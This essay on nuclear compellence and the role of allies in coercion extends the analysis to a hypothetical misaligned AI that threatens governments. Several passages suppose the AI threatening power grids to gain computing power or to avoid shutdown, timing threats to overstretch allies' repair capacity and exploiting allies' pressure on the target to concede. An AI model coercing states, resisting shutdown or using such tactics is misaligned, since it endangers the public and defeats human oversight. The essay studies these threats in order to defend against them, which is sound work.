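# Allies, third parties and human collaborators when an AI coerces states

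## Coercion, threats and the record of nuclear compellence

In international politics, coercion means threatening or inflicting harm to get another party to do what one wants, while leaving it the choice to comply. States have tried to coerce others with blockades, bombing and economic sanctions, and since 1945 a few have also had nuclear weapons. These weapons have been less useful for coercion than their destructive power would suggest. Nuclear-armed states have made demands of much weaker countries and gained nothing, and political scientists disagree about why. One explanation is that allies supported the target or restrained the state making the threat.

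In all of those cases, a government made the threats. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, could in principle threaten governments too. It is an open question whether allies, neutral states, companies and private individuals would weaken its threats in the same way. The nuclear record is a reasonable place to start, because nuclear-armed states could also do immense harm and still had trouble making others obey.

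### Coercion, compellence, deterrence and force

Coercion can combine harm already done with the threat of more. After destroying Hiroshima in August 1945, the United States threatened to go on dropping atomic bombs until Japan surrendered. This counts as coercion because Japan could still decide whether to surrender.

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling divided coercive threats into two kinds, deterrence and compellence (Sechser 2011, *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*). A deterrent threat is meant to stop someone from doing something they have not yet done, as when the United States put its nuclear forces on alert in October 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from intervening on its own in the war between Israel and its neighbours. A compellent threat is meant to force a change in the present situation. The famous case is President Kennedy's demand in October 1962 that the Soviet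 Union dismantle and remove its missiles in Cuba.

Compellence differs from what *Threading the Needle*, a 2025 article on crises between nuclear powers, calls brute force. An army that uses brute force attains its objective directly, without needing the other side's consent. The Gulf crisis of 1990–91 involved both. The United States and its partners first made a compellent threat, telling Iraq to leave Kuwait. When Iraq refused, they drove its army out.

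In each of these episodes, the threatener is the party that makes the demand and the threat, and the target is the state that receives them. A third party is any other state, company or group that can change the outcome.

A misaligned AI would be coercing a state if it demanded something of the government, such as more computing power or an end to attempts to shut it down, and threatened harm if the government refused, such as an attack on the electricity grid. This doesn't include a government using AI to strengthen its own threats, since the government is still the one making them, or an AI seizing a data centre without first demanding it, which would be taking by force. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a misaligned AI coercing a state.

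### What happened to 210 threats

Much of the argument about nuclear compellence depends on a count in *Standoffs*, a chapter of Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). The chapter uses Sechser's data set of 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. Several states sometimes made a threat together, so the 210 episodes yield 242 pairs of one threatener and one target. An episode qualifies if a state demanded a material change in the status quo and threatened military force, either in words or through actions such as troop movements. The data set excludes demands between states already at war, so it leaves out Hiroshima. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand and the threatener did not have to use force.

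The threatener had nuclear weapons in 49 of the 242 pairs. Ten of those threats succeeded, or 20%, against 32% for threateners without nuclear weapons. That difference is significant only at the 90% level, a loose standard. Sechser and Fuhrmann then estimated the chance of success while holding other factors equal, including conventional military strength, the history of conflict between the two states, the stakes, and whether the threatener had mobilised or staged a show of force. The estimates were 29% with nuclear weapons and 41% without, a difference that was not statistically significant and could easily have arisen by chance. The results show no sign of the advantage nuclear weapons would be expected to give, though they don't prove that the weapons make threats less effective.

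| Measure in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study | Nuclear-armed threatener | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Success, raw | 20% | 32% |
| Success, raw, where only the threatener had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other pairs) |
| Success, modelled | 29% | 41% |
| Success, modelled, against targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |
| Shows of force during the crisis | 78% | 74% |

The result held when they relaxed the definition of success, first to allow limited force with fewer than 100 deaths on the target's side, then to accept compliance with only some of the demands. It also held when they looked only at the years after 1945. Territorial negotiations look much the same. In the book's separate analysis of 348 territorial disputes, nuclear-armed states won concessions 35% of the time and other states 36%, according to Perkovich (2017) in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*.

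The ten successes come from only seven crises, because a joint threat counts once for each state that made it. Three of the ten are a single demand by the United States, Britain and France in 1994 that Bosnian Serb forces pull their heavy artillery back from Sarajevo. States threatened or implied a nuclear attack in only two of the seven crises, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962.

Statistics like these can miss the few crises that matter most, so the book also examines 19 episodes of nuclear brinkmanship individually. (Some happened after 2001, so not all of them are among the 210 threats.) Nine are failures. Perkovich lists among them the Soviet ultimatums over Berlin, the American attempt to make North Korea release the captured ship *Pueblo* in 1968, President Nixon's secret nuclear alert of 1969, and North Korea's threats of 2013. The other ten have a reputation as successes, including the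 American threats during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet border conflict with China in 1969. Sechser and Fuhrmann judge none of the ten to be an "unequivocal" success for nuclear coercion.

### The dispute over the cases

Other scholars counted differently and found the opposite. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009) studied 36 crises involving at least one nuclear-armed state and found that a state with a nuclear monopoly was more likely to prevail, though the advantage faded when both sides had nuclear weapons. Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with the larger arsenal tended to win.

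Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that these studies rest on the wrong cases. About 85% of the crisis observations in the database that Beardsley and Asal used contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union protested. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither had demanded anything of the other. It also does not separate successful threats from victories in war, so the Gulf War counts as a win for the coalition even though Iraq had rejected its ultimatum.

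Kroenig has replied that something must be wrong with the other data set too, because in it even conventional military strength makes no difference to who gets their way. Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that theories of bargaining predict this result, since states take relative strength into account before a crisis starts. This is a fair defence, but it also weakens their case, because if strength can shape events beforehand without affecting the success rate, nuclear weapons could do so as well.

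Beardsley makes a version of this point in *Roundtable XI-15* (2020), by Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, a set of reviews of the book with a response. He argues that a state in a strong position asks for more, so its failures may reflect the size of its demands. States also choose whether to build nuclear weapons. If those that build them are unusually ambitious, or have done badly at coercion before, comparing them with other states will hide whatever the weapons add. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none, especially with only 49 nuclear cases.

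Sechser and Fuhrmann had checked some of this. A smaller share of nuclear-armed threateners' demands concerned territory or leadership (51%, against 72% for other threateners), so they do not seem to have picked harder fights. A model that estimates both whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat works produced the same result. Sechser and Fuhrmann have less evidence on the choice to build weapons. They point out in the roundtable that China and North Korea seem to have wanted the bomb because they feared blackmail, not because they wanted to practise it, but they concede that this needs more research.

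The most thorough rethinking of the cases is *Compelling with the Bomb*, a 2024 draft by the political scientists Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser, whose final version appeared in 2026 as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. They object that both camps have mostly studied threats by states that happened to own nuclear weapons. Of the roughly fifty pairs in Sechser's data with a nuclear-armed threatener, they find an actual nuclear threat in six. Sechser and Fuhrmann included the rest on purpose, to test the common claim that merely possessing nuclear weapons gives leverage. Downes and Glaser's own list, which also includes threats made during wars, has ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945. They count three as plausible successes: Japan in 1945, Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969.

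Their explanation depends on which states are still in the crisis when the threat is made. A government that expects to lose, or does not care enough, usually gives way early or never starts the dispute. The states that remain are well matched in commitment and strength, so nobody can predict the outcome from the size of their arsenals. But when the nuclear threat comes as a surprise, a large advantage in the power to inflict harm should matter, because the target entered the dispute without expecting the threat and now has to take it into account.

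Downes and Glaser code four of the ten threats as at least partly a surprise. Two of those four succeeded, compared with one of the other six. Ten cases are too few to prove that surprise makes a threat more likely to succeed, but the distinction matters for AI because an AI system's first coercive demand would probably surprise its target. If Downes and Glaser are right, the long list of governments that stood firm against nuclear-armed states is less reassuring than it looks, because many of them had already decided that the dispute was worth the risk.

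### Why threats fail, and where allies come in

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats failed partly because nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing things. Threateners mostly want territory, hostages, fugitives or a change of policy. A nuclear strike delivers none of these and may destroy the thing in dispute. The United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority over Afghanistan in 2001, but this did not help it find Osama bin Laden. Where force could achieve the goal, conventional forces were usually enough.

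Carrying out the threat would also do serious harm to the state that made it. Other states could impose sanctions, isolate it, ally against it or build nuclear weapons of their own. Britain and France met an international uproar in 1956 for using conventional force at Suez, and a nuclear attack would have brought a far worse reaction. Finally, a coercer seldom has enough at stake to justify accepting such consequences. It wants to change a situation it has often tolerated for years, while the target is defending what it already has.

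Leaders could try to get round this by using alerts or forward deployments to raise the risk of a nuclear war that nobody chooses. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that leaders rarely make such threats because they dislike giving up control.

This argument treats third parties mainly as a reason against carrying out the threat. They might also help the target to hold out, but the statistics do not test this, and support from the target's allies is not among the control variables that the chapter names. Beardsley complains in the roundtable that the authors "do not address issues of alliances and nuclear umbrellas", an umbrella being a nuclear state's promise to protect an ally. Downes and Glaser also leave allied help out of their framework, whose six factors cover the nuclear and conventional balance, the interests of both sides and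 the norm against nuclear use.

Support from allies may help targets resist nuclear coercion. Beardsley notes that in all the major failures the book examines, the target either had nuclear weapons or was the protégé of a state that did, though fear of nuclear retaliation would explain this pattern equally well. Targets can evidently also refuse a nuclear-armed state with little or no help. Iran held its American hostages from 1979 to 1981 after breaking with its only nuclear patron, and the Taliban government refused to hand over bin Laden in 2001, when hardly any state recognised it. Allied backing is therefore one explanation among several, and the evidence for it has to come from work that looks at allies directly, such as Ohnishi's comparison of five crises.

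### Two conditions

Third parties can change the target's decision or the threatener's. The simple calculation below uses invented numbers to distinguish these two effects.

Let H be the harm that the threatener threatens, q the chance that the target suffers it after resisting, and a the chance that the target suffers it even after complying. D is the cost of conceding. Resistance then costs the target q × H on average. Compliance costs a × H, plus D. The target concedes when resistance is the dearer of the two, which is to say when

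(q − a) × H > D

Suppose H = 100, q = 0.30, a = 0.05 and D = 20. The left side is 0.25 × 100 = 25, which is more than 20, so the target concedes. Now suppose allies send air defences and repair crews and help guard the grid. This reduces the harm, H, to 80 and the chance of suffering it, q, to 0.20. The left side is now 0.15 × 80 = 12, which is less than 20, so the target resists, although the demand has not changed.

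In this example, the lower probability weakens the threat more than the lower harm does. With q at 0.20 and the harm still at 100, the left side is 15 and the target already resists. With the harm at 80 and q still at 0.30, it is 20, which leaves the target indifferent. The threat also weakens if a, the chance of being hit even after complying, rises. If the target comes to think that a is 10%, the left side for the original threat is only 20, and the target no longer has a reason to concede. A threatener therefore has to be believed when it promises to hold back as well as when it threatens, and that could be hard for an AI whose goals nobody understands.

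The second condition concerns the threatener. Let B be what it gains by carrying out the threat, perhaps the disputed object itself or a reputation that will help with the next target. K is its own cost of acting, and R is the cost that third parties impose on it. It acts when

B > K + R

With B = 15, K = 10 and R = 10, the threatener would gain 15 and lose 20, so it holds back. With R = 0, it would lose only 10, so it acts. Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasons for failure fit this inequality. B is small because the stakes are modest and the weapon cannot be used to seize what the threatener wants, while R is large because of the backlash. The threatener's own allies can also raise R by withholding support, as they have done in several historical crises.

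The two conditions are connected because a target that believes B is smaller than K + R will not expect the threatener to act on purpose, so its estimate of q drops to the risk of accident or miscalculation. Third parties who can punish the threatener may therefore save the target from having to concede, even if they send it nothing.

If the threatener were an AI, how much of this protection survived would depend heavily on R. Dan Reiter, another reviewer in the roundtable, argues that backlash may count for little when the stakes are high enough. Sechser and Fuhrmann respond that nuclear blackmail might still work in some circumstances: the threatener is weak in conventional arms, its survival is at stake, or it expects no serious backlash. They had states such as Pakistan in mind, but a misaligned AI could plausibly meet all three conditions at once. It would have no army, it might be trying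 to avoid being shut down, and it would have no trade to lose and no voters to answer to. R would still be above zero, because an AI system runs on chips and electricity that companies supply and people maintain, and a third party able to cut these off could punish it.

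## When allies back the target

An ally can support a threatened state by sending supplies that help it withstand the harm, promising to punish whoever inflicts the harm, or making it worse for the state to give in. These measures affect different parts of the state's decision, so a threatener that can counter one of them may still face the others.

### What each kind of help changes

The target concedes when (q − a) × H > D, where H is the threatened harm, q is the chance of that harm if the target resists, a is the chance of it if the target complies, and D is the target's loss from conceding.

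Material aid such as spare transformers, field hospitals and emergency loans mostly reduces H, while air defences and guards reduce q.

A promise to retaliate raises R, the cost that third parties impose on the threatener for acting, and so lowers the target's estimate of q, though it doesn't repair any damage. Such promises are hard to make believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, recall President de Gaulle's doubt that the United States would trade New York for Paris. They also cite a 2014 study by Fuhrmann and Sechser, which found that countries with a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state were less likely to become targets in violent military disputes. This suggests that threateners take treaties seriously, but it is better evidence about whom they attack than about who resists a demand.

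Penalties for giving in raise D. Without allied help, the target in the earlier example conceded because D was 20, against 25 for holding out. If an ally threatens to withdraw aid worth 10 should the target surrender, D rises to 30 and the target holds out. But the target is no safer than before, because the ally has only made surrender worse. This is harsh unless the ally also provides material help.

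An ally can discourage a state from conceding without threatening a specific penalty. During the Berlin crises of 1958–61, the Soviet Union demanded that the Western powers give up their position in West Berlin. Losing the city would not have threatened the United States' survival, but American leaders feared that a concession would destroy Western Europe's trust in their promises and invite further demands.

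Allies also influence which threats anyone makes. The political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds, Jesse Johnson and Ahra Wu studied alliances and the start of disputes from 1816 to 2000. They found that the strength of a target's allies and those allies' foreign-policy positions both help deter challengers, according to Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015). If threateners avoid well-protected states, the states they do threaten will tend to be those whose allies looked weak or half-hearted, so a study of crises alone will understate how much allies matter.

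### Five crises compared

*Compellence and Nuclear Weapons* (Ohnishi, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct test in the nuclear record. It compares five confrontations between nuclear-armed states. Ohnishi began with two recent failures, the American pressure on North Korea in 2017–18 and Russia's threats during the war in Ukraine. He then took the two most plausible successes he could find, Cuba in 1962 and the Soviet border conflict with China in 1969. He added Berlin because it involved the same two parties as Cuba at nearly the same time.

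Isolation of the target is one of seven factors in his framework. The others are the terms of the demand, the type of pressure, urgency, the seriousness of the threat, its credibility, and whether the threatener offered something in return. He divides these factors into fourteen questions and answers each for every crisis, treating Berlin as two crises. He reasons that a state with friends can get resources to counter the threat, diplomatic help in ending the crisis, and perhaps an ally to fight beside it. The table shows how he coded isolation, along with a count of all his answers that favoured the threatener, excluding those he marked as partial or mixed.

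| Crisis | Threatener | Target | Target without outside support? | Answers favouring the threatener, of 14 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1958–59 | Soviet Union | United States | No | 4 | Failed |
| Berlin, 1961 | Soviet Union | United States | No | 4 | Failed |
| Cuba, 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | No | 8 | Succeeded |
| Sino-Soviet border, 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Yes | 8 | Succeeded |
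| Korea, 2017–18 | United States | North Korea | Partly | 7 | Failed |
| Ukraine, 2022–23 | Russia | United States | No | 8 | Failed |

Only one target, China in 1969, was clearly alone, and it gave way. China knew it had no superpower ally. The United States was trying to improve relations, but nobody expected American forces to join a war between China and the Soviet Union. Three of the five better-supported targets, or four if North Korea counts as supported, did not give way. So far this fits the idea that allies make targets more likely to resist, but Cuba and Korea fit it badly and deserve a closer look.

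Ohnishi codes the Soviet Union as supported in 1962 because it could have acted through the Warsaw Pact, its alliance with the communist states of Eastern Europe, in an all-out war. That is true, but the alliance seems to have changed little. Poland and East Germany could not have protected Soviet cities from American missiles, and they added little to the retaliation that Washington already feared, so H and q in the model stayed roughly the same.

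Cuba may even have pushed its ally, the Soviet Union, towards conceding. Fidel Castro wrote to Premier Khrushchev that an American attack was imminent and urged him to use nuclear weapons first. Soviet troops on the island had just shot down an American reconnaissance plane without Moscow's permission. An ally that wants to escalate makes disaster more likely, and Khrushchev had reason to fear that he was losing control. Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba. Since the Soviet Union had sent the missiles mainly to defend Cuba, this promise made it easier to remove them.

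North Korea's position was nearly the reverse. It had a treaty under which China would automatically give military assistance if it was attacked, but China did not consider itself bound to intervene in a situation that North Korea had caused, and the North Koreans understood this. They still refused, for reasons that the other terms of the model explain. The United States was demanding complete denuclearisation from a government that was far weaker in conventional arms and relied on nuclear weapons to survive, so D was enormous. Compliance did not look safe either. American officials said they did not seek the collapse of the regime, but North Korean hackers had obtained American and South Korean war plans that included attacks on its leaders. Libya's government had also been overthrown after it gave up its nuclear programme. When D is that high and a is not far below q, a target can keep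 refusing with almost no support from allies.

Ohnishi himself gives isolation a modest role. He concludes that three things probably mattered most: a demand that does not threaten the target's vital interests; actual use of conventional forces, when the threatener is relying on the risk of losing control; and enough superiority to destroy the target's arsenal first, when the threatener threatens a deliberate nuclear strike. He includes isolation among the conditions for success only for deliberate threats, and the only success of that kind was in 1969. He thinks isolation may have made Soviet superiority more frightening to China. He also says that two successes cannot establish the conditions for success. Because he chose his cases partly by how they ended, the proportions in the table mean very little.

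Russia had eight answers in its favour over Ukraine, as many as either of the threateners that succeeded, and still failed. Counting allies or other advantages is a poor substitute for asking what a particular ally could do about a particular threat.

### Ukraine and the threatened helper

Ohnishi codes the United States, rather than Ukraine, as the target in the Ukrainian case, because he wanted to study confrontations between nuclear-armed states and because Washington was the main audience for Russia's nuclear threats. Russia was demanding that the United States stop arming Ukraine, so the case tests whether a threatener can frighten an ally into withdrawing its support.

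Between February 2022 and the end of 2023, Russia said or did something that could count as a nuclear threat almost every month. At one point, according to reporting that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. The Biden administration also ran a simulation in which Moscow demanded an end to all military aid. The United States and its partners still sent more and better weapons, imposed sanctions on Russia, and reinforced NATO's eastern members.

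Ohnishi attributes the failure partly to distance. The United States was supplying a war without fighting in it, so many steps lay between a shipment of shells and a nuclear exchange, and leaders could believe they would have time to stop. Russia set no deadline for ending the supplies and offered nothing in return. This did not change even after September 2022, when a Russian pilot misunderstood an instruction and fired missiles at a British reconnaissance plane, which missed.

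That verdict covers only Russia's attempt to end support that Ukraine was already receiving. Ohnishi treats Russia's warnings against direct intervention, and against supplying particular weapons, as deterrence and leaves them out. Those warnings look more successful. NATO members did not send troops to fight or impose a no-fly zone, and the more powerful weapons arrived gradually. President Biden refused for months to let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia, in large part because he feared escalation, and allowed it only in November 2024. Short stocks, domestic politics and other considerations also held Western governments back, so nobody can say how much of the delay the threats caused. But a threatener can benefit a good deal from delaying help to its target.

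A state that depends on one ally has to listen if that ally changes its mind and wants a settlement. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing for about a week, and restored both once Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. European governments have since taken on more of the cost of supporting Ukraine, and in December 2025 the European Union's leaders agreed to lend it €90 billion for 2026 and 2027.

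### Allies who want a settlement

A notorious example is Czechoslovakia in 1938. Germany demanded the Sudetenland, a border region with a large German-speaking population. Czechoslovakia had an army, fortifications and a treaty of alliance with France. But the French and British governments badly wanted to avoid a war, so they pressed it to hand the region over and led it to expect that it would fight alone if it refused. *Munich Conference* (Harrigan and Miller, 2023) describes the meeting of 29–30 September as the formal capitulation to Hitler's demands by Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, and his French ally. Czechoslovakia, which was excluded from the meeting, accepted the terms, and German troops occupied Prague less than six months later.

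By withdrawing, France made defeat more likely and probably more damaging if the target resisted. The allies also misjudged a, the chance that the target would suffer the threatened harm even after complying. An ally that recommends concession implicitly vouches that the threatener will hold back once the target complies. The ally may have no good basis for that assurance, and if it is wrong, the target will be harmed first.

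Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist*, study this kind of influence with a formal model of a challenger, a target and the target's ally. The alliance affects how much the challenger demands. It also affects the target's response, because a target that values the alliance highly has reason to follow its ally's recommendation to settle. Their statistical analysis supports this result.

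The simple model can show the same pressure with one more term. Let L be what the target would lose if it resisted against its ally's advice and the ally abandoned it. The target then concedes when

(q − a) × H + L > D

In the earlier example, the left side was 12 with allied air defences and repair crews, and the target resisted because D was 20. If the ally makes future protection worth 10 conditional on a settlement, the left side rises to 22 and the target gives way, even with the air defences still in place. L can be larger when the alliance is more valuable, so a close ally is the target's best protection against coercion but also the party best able to make it succeed.

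Fang and colleagues present restraint of this kind as a contribution to peace, and often it will be. A government that expects unconditional backing might reject a reasonable offer and start a war. But a peaceful outcome can also be what the threatener wanted. Any assessment of whether allies make threats fail therefore has to count the pressure they put on the target to concede as well as the support they give it. An AI could exploit that pressure. If an attack on one country's electricity grid would also disrupt its neighbours' grids, the neighbours would have a selfish reason to advise compliance.

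A threatener can also benefit when its own allies are weakly committed to it. Anderson, Debs and Monteiro (2019) argue in *General Nuclear Compellence* that a state can gain concessions simply by acquiring nuclear weapons, without a crisis or even an explicit threat. Other governments see that any future conflict with it could now turn nuclear, so they adjust their policies in advance. The pressure should be greatest when the new nuclear state has weaker conventional forces than its adversaries and its allies have promised it little, because such a state is most likely to be left with nuclear weapons as its only option.

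What happens next depends on how much the main ally cares about the state's security. An ally with a strong interest will promise more protection, hoping to make nuclear use unnecessary, and adversaries will also make concessions. An ally with little interest will back away to avoid being dragged into a nuclear war. The new nuclear state is then even more isolated and dangerous, so its adversaries have more reason to appease it.

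France, by contrast, had a strong American commitment when it tested its first bomb in 1960. The United States had between 340,000 and 440,000 troops in Europe in the years before the test, and NATO's guarantee covered France, so the bomb did not greatly increase the risk of nuclear war. According to Anderson and colleagues, France mainly gained independence from Washington, which had to accept the removal of French forces from NATO's command structure and of American forces from French soil. They also use the cases of China, Israel and South Africa to support their theory, and acknowledge that other causes may have contributed to the changes they describe.

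A misaligned AI would resemble the weakest state in this theory because it would have no patron to protect it, reassure it or offer it a safer way out. Governments might start making concessions once they understood what it could do. But the theory assumes that everyone knows the new nuclear state has the weapon and roughly when it might use it. If an AI's abilities and aims were uncertain, governments would not know what it could do or when it might act, and they might respond by trying to shut it down.

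### Would an ally back down before a machine?

In the main experiment in *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz asked British citizens and Members of Parliament how they would respond to a threat that a machine would carry out. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. The respondents therefore come from an ally of the invaded country, and the threat is meant to keep that ally from helping.

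All of them first read a version in which the warning did not mention nuclear weapons, then one with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. Some read that Putin kept control of the launch. Others read that Russia had announced that an AI system would launch automatically if its sensors detected a NATO attack, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on.

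Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. They first surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023. In February 2024 they surveyed about 1,060 people, using milder wording that no longer stressed that a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024 the polling company YouGov put the milder version to 117 MPs. Because that group was small, each MP read both explicit threats, in random order.

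After an explicit threat, 56% of the first public sample thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 35% after the vague warning. Support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. Fear of the threat also made people less willing to take military action that Putin had not forbidden, which matters for an ally that hopes to stay safe by sending only modest help.

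Automating the threat also had an effect, though a less consistent one. In the first sample, people put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. 20% strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. In the second sample, automation again made the threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

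| Result among 117 MPs | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Reluctance to cross the line, seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated risk of accidental nuclear use | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change MPs' estimates of the likelihood of a strike or the risk of an accident, but it did make them more willing to stay out. Support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower under the automated threat than under the one Putin controlled, and 13.3 points lower than under the vague warning. On the full seven-point scale, support differed by only 0.18 points between the two explicit threats.

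The MPs became more cautious even though they did not think the strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates, since the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer as they could with a person. That added uncertainty about a catastrophe may have led some to prefer the safer course. Backing down might also be easier to explain to voters if the threat was unprecedented. The experiment tested neither explanation.

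These are survey answers, and a government in a real crisis would have intelligence, advisers and allies to consult. Most MPs did not change their position. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects "meaningful but modest" and raise a practical difficulty that their scenario assumed away. A state would struggle to prove that it had automated a launch, since it would be very unlikely to share the software's source code with its enemies and would have a strong incentive to bluff.

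The results transfer only partly to a misaligned AI. The argument for automation is that it lets a leader commit to a threat, because the machine will launch even when a sensible person would not, since nobody has programmed it to consider the consequences. A misaligned AI making demands would have goals, and it might hold back if carrying out the threat endangered them. The target could not assume that it would act automatically, so this source of credibility might disappear. But the discomfort of dealing with something nobody understands could easily be greater than in the survey, where a human ruler had at least chosen the demand and could perhaps switch the system off.

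### What an ally could do against an AI

There is no direct evidence on how allies would help a state that an AI was threatening, so the case rests on reasoning. If the AI threatened one country's electricity grid, an ally could send transformers, generators and engineers able to run substations by hand. It could also supply clean computers and store copies of essential records abroad. This help would reduce H, and experts who found and closed the AI's way into the network would reduce q. The ally could provide all of this without knowing the AI's goals.

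Retaliation would be harder to arrange but not impossible. An ally with jurisdiction over the data centres could threaten to cut their power if the AI attacked, provided the AI valued those machines and had no copies running beyond the ally's reach. That is a large condition, because a threat to switch off one of a hundred copies might add almost nothing to R.

Allies could also agree in advance that none of them would hand over computing power or legal protection under threat, and that any government that did would lose access to shared networks. This agreement would raise D for every member. Unlike a stock of spare transformers, it would not run out if several countries needed it at once.

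The central weakness of material aid is that it can run out. Suppose five allied countries each face a possible harm of 100, with q at 0.30, a at 0.05 and D at 20, and each has repair crews that can reduce the harm in any one country by 5. If the AI threatens only one country, all five send their crews there. The harm falls to 75, the left side of the condition is 18.75, which is below D, and the target resists. If the AI threatens all five, each keeps its crews at home. The harm is then 95 in every country, the left side is 23.75, which is above D, and they all concede. The alliance has the same resources in both cases, but they are enough for only one emergency.

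However, an AI might lose some credibility by threatening many states together. It would have to convince five governments that it could and would attack them all, and an attack on that scale would be more likely to damage the power stations and chip supplies the AI depends on. If the governments noticed this and lowered their estimate of q from 0.30 to 0.25, the left side would fall to 19 and they would resist. The figures are invented and small changes in them can reverse the result, so we cannot tell from the example which effect would be stronger.

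It would be worse if allies depended on the same compromised systems, because then even a single threatened country might get little help. Allies that run the same cloud services and industrial software can't safely replace one another's systems if the AI has access to all of them. It might read their messages and learn which repairs were coming. An ally that tried to cut power to a data centre could also find that its own controls no longer responded. The target would have as many allies as before, but their help would change neither H nor q. The Soviet Union's allies in 1962 could do similarly little to change either, for different reasons.

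Allied backing would therefore depend heavily on how much the allies differ from each other. A small country whose engineers can still operate the grid manually might be more useful than a rich one with identical software. Leeds observed, in Rice University's account, that policymakers can't control much of what causes conflict, but they can choose their allies and decide how to coordinate with them. Against an AI, most of that coordination would have to happen in peacetime, when governments would need to store spare parts, test manual controls and agree on a way to talk without the internet.

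## When third parties restrain the threatener

Outsiders who cannot protect a target may still be able to restrain whoever is threatening it. They do this by raising R, the cost they add to the threatener's own cost K, until the two together exceed its gain B. The threatener's own ally can raise R by objecting, and by withholding bases, money or troops if the objection fails. A rival can warn that it will strike back. The wider world can condemn the threatener, trade less with it or arm against it, and a careful threatener will expect this without being warned.

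It is hard to tell how often such pressure works, because a threatener that holds back may never have meant to act.

### Truman, Attlee and the atomic bomb

In late November 1950, after Chinese troops had driven back the American-led forces in Korea, a reporter asked President Truman whether the steps he might take included the atomic bomb. He answered that they included every weapon the United States had, and that there had always been active consideration of using it. *The President's News Conference* (Truman, 1950) also records him saying that the commander in the field would have charge of the weapons. That commander was General MacArthur, whom British newspapers were already criticising. The White House clarified the same day that only the president could authorise the bomb's use and that he had not done so.

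Truman's remarks frightened his allies, although they were not a compellent threat because he had attached no demand to them. Time's *An Airplane Named Cathay* described press, politicians and public across Europe realizing that a third world war was possible. That evening the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, told a cheering House of Commons that he would go to Washington.

Attlee briefly got most of what he wanted. According to *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950), Truman told him on 7 December that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said no, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better. Truman's officials had advised him to make no commitment that restricted American action, and the next day they drafted a weaker public statement. It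 said that Truman hoped never to have to use the bomb and intended to keep Attlee informed of developments, as the New Zealand Press Association's *Meeting Communist Threat* reported. The Americans then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British left it out of the copy they handed over but kept it in their own files.

Politicians in Attlee's Labour Party later claimed that his trip had stopped Truman from using the bomb. The Spectator (1958) called this a myth, and the archives largely support that view. *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988) finds that Truman and his senior advisers never seriously considered using nuclear weapons in those weeks. Military planners saw a use for them only in protecting a retreat, and MacArthur soon reported that the front was stabilising.

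But allied opinion had mattered before Attlee's trip. In mid-November State Department officials rejected using the bomb, partly because they expected it to shatter unity at the United Nations and cost the United States respect in Asia. In January 1951 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told colleagues that threatening to use it would "frighten our allies to death" without worrying the Soviet Union.

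Britain could also refuse to host American bombers. In July 1950 the United States wanted to send it bombers carrying every part of an atomic bomb except the nuclear core. The Royal Air Force would not accept them without political approval, and Attlee's cabinet agreed only on condition that the publicity made the move look routine. Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, argues that the United States was determined to keep the decision to use the bomb for itself, but that British views restrained it somewhat because it would need allies in a general war.

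British influence had clear limits. A 1943 agreement required British consent before the United States used the bomb, but members of Congress objected to this requirement and American negotiators got rid of it in January 1948. In April 1951, while the British government was protesting about MacArthur, Truman sent bombers with complete atomic weapons across the Pacific, though he did not authorise their use.

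### The Taiwan Strait

In 1954–55 and again in 1958, China shelled small islands just off its coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. President Eisenhower said publicly in March 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against strictly military targets. Britain and Canada made clear that they would not fight for the islands. China never tried to invade the main ones, so Eisenhower never had to decide whether to go ahead without his allies.

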